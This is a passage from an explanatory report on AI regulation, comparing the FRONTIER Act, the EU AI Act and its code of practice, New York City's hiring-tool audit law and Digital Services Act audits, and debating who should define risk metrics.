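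Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and disobeying would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. One national rule would be simpler to follow, but if Congress weakened the audit provisions before passing the bill, Illinois could not impose stronger ones.

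Companies have an interest in these definitions too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic floated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Lawmakers may have their own good reasons to use a similar test, since a power to halt a product needs limits.

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are unclear. In August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two committees on 23 July.

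### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers more everyday harm than the American laws. It treats AI as high-risk in uses such as hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. Providers of these systems must test them against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and write a plan for monitoring them after sale. The Act thus requires pre-specification, but the provider chooses the metrics, thresholds and plan, and in most cases certifies its own compliance.

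These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. They would probably not apply to the cleaning company's chatbot, because advice about household products is not on the high-risk list. If the company used the same model to screen job applicants, it would have to comply.

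Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and most meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code asks them to define "systemic risk tiers" that are measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, but the developer decides how much higher. A tier just above its current model and a tier several generations ahead would both meet this requirement.

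The code sets firmer rules about who does what inside the company. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. This division closely resembles the three lines model. Developers should also have independent outsiders evaluate an AI model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that searches half-heartedly could also use it.

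Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. The power to evaluate models matters most here, because it lets the Commission use a metric that the developer didn't choose.

### Employers who decided whether the law applied

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish the results and notify applicants.

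The city defined the metric, called the impact ratio, itself. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Ratios below 0.8 often count as a warning sign in discrimination cases.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. An employer could skip the audit by concluding that its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than an interview.

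For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided theirs fell outside it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, hence the title. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they didn't have to publish them.

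The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few applicants would know that an algorithm had rejected them, let alone that the employer should have published an audit.

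### Paid audits of large platforms

Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those the EU's Digital Services Act has required of the largest online platforms since 2023. The Commission designates any service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so these platforms can't decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply. Each platform chooses an auditor and pays for a yearly audit. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year.

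The act's duties are often vague. Platforms must, for example, take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks to society. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can question these benchmarks but often has no official standard to use instead.

Auditors published their first reports in late 2024 and a second round a year later. They found that platforms had broken particular duties, so auditors will sometimes report bad news about the companies that pay them. But the results are hard to compare, because a platform with demanding benchmarks can fail where one with laxer benchmarks passes. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audits existed.

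### Should lawmakers define the measures?

The case for leaving definitions to companies is that nobody yet knows the right ones. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected. Laws like SB 53 are meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a related argument for the FRONTIER Act, which licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

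New York City's law on hiring tools specified a metric for race and sex but not for age or disability, so an employer can publish an audit with flawless results even if its tool rejects most disabled applicants. Changing a metric in a statute is also slow.

If a company faces penalties for breaking its framework but none for writing a weak one, it has a reason to promise less. By June 2026, xAI had removed the numerical limits it had published the year before. Nothing shows that the new laws caused this, but a company without a limit can't be fined for exceeding it. Letting each company define its own measures also produces worse evidence. If two developers define a threshold differently and both report that their models are below it, lawmakers can't tell which model is more dangerous or what a common rule should be.

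Kalkar and colleagues warn that verification could look independent while taking place "largely on developers' terms". They work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation and could gain from compulsory checks. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs, including one who went to Anthropic and one who went to OpenAI. People on both sides of the argument have something at stake, but that doesn't show which side is right.

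Kalkar and colleagues suggest a way to keep methods flexible without leaving them to the company. The verifier would specify in advance its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. A separate oversight body would check that the verifier's requests for information were proportionate. If the company withheld something important, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding it.
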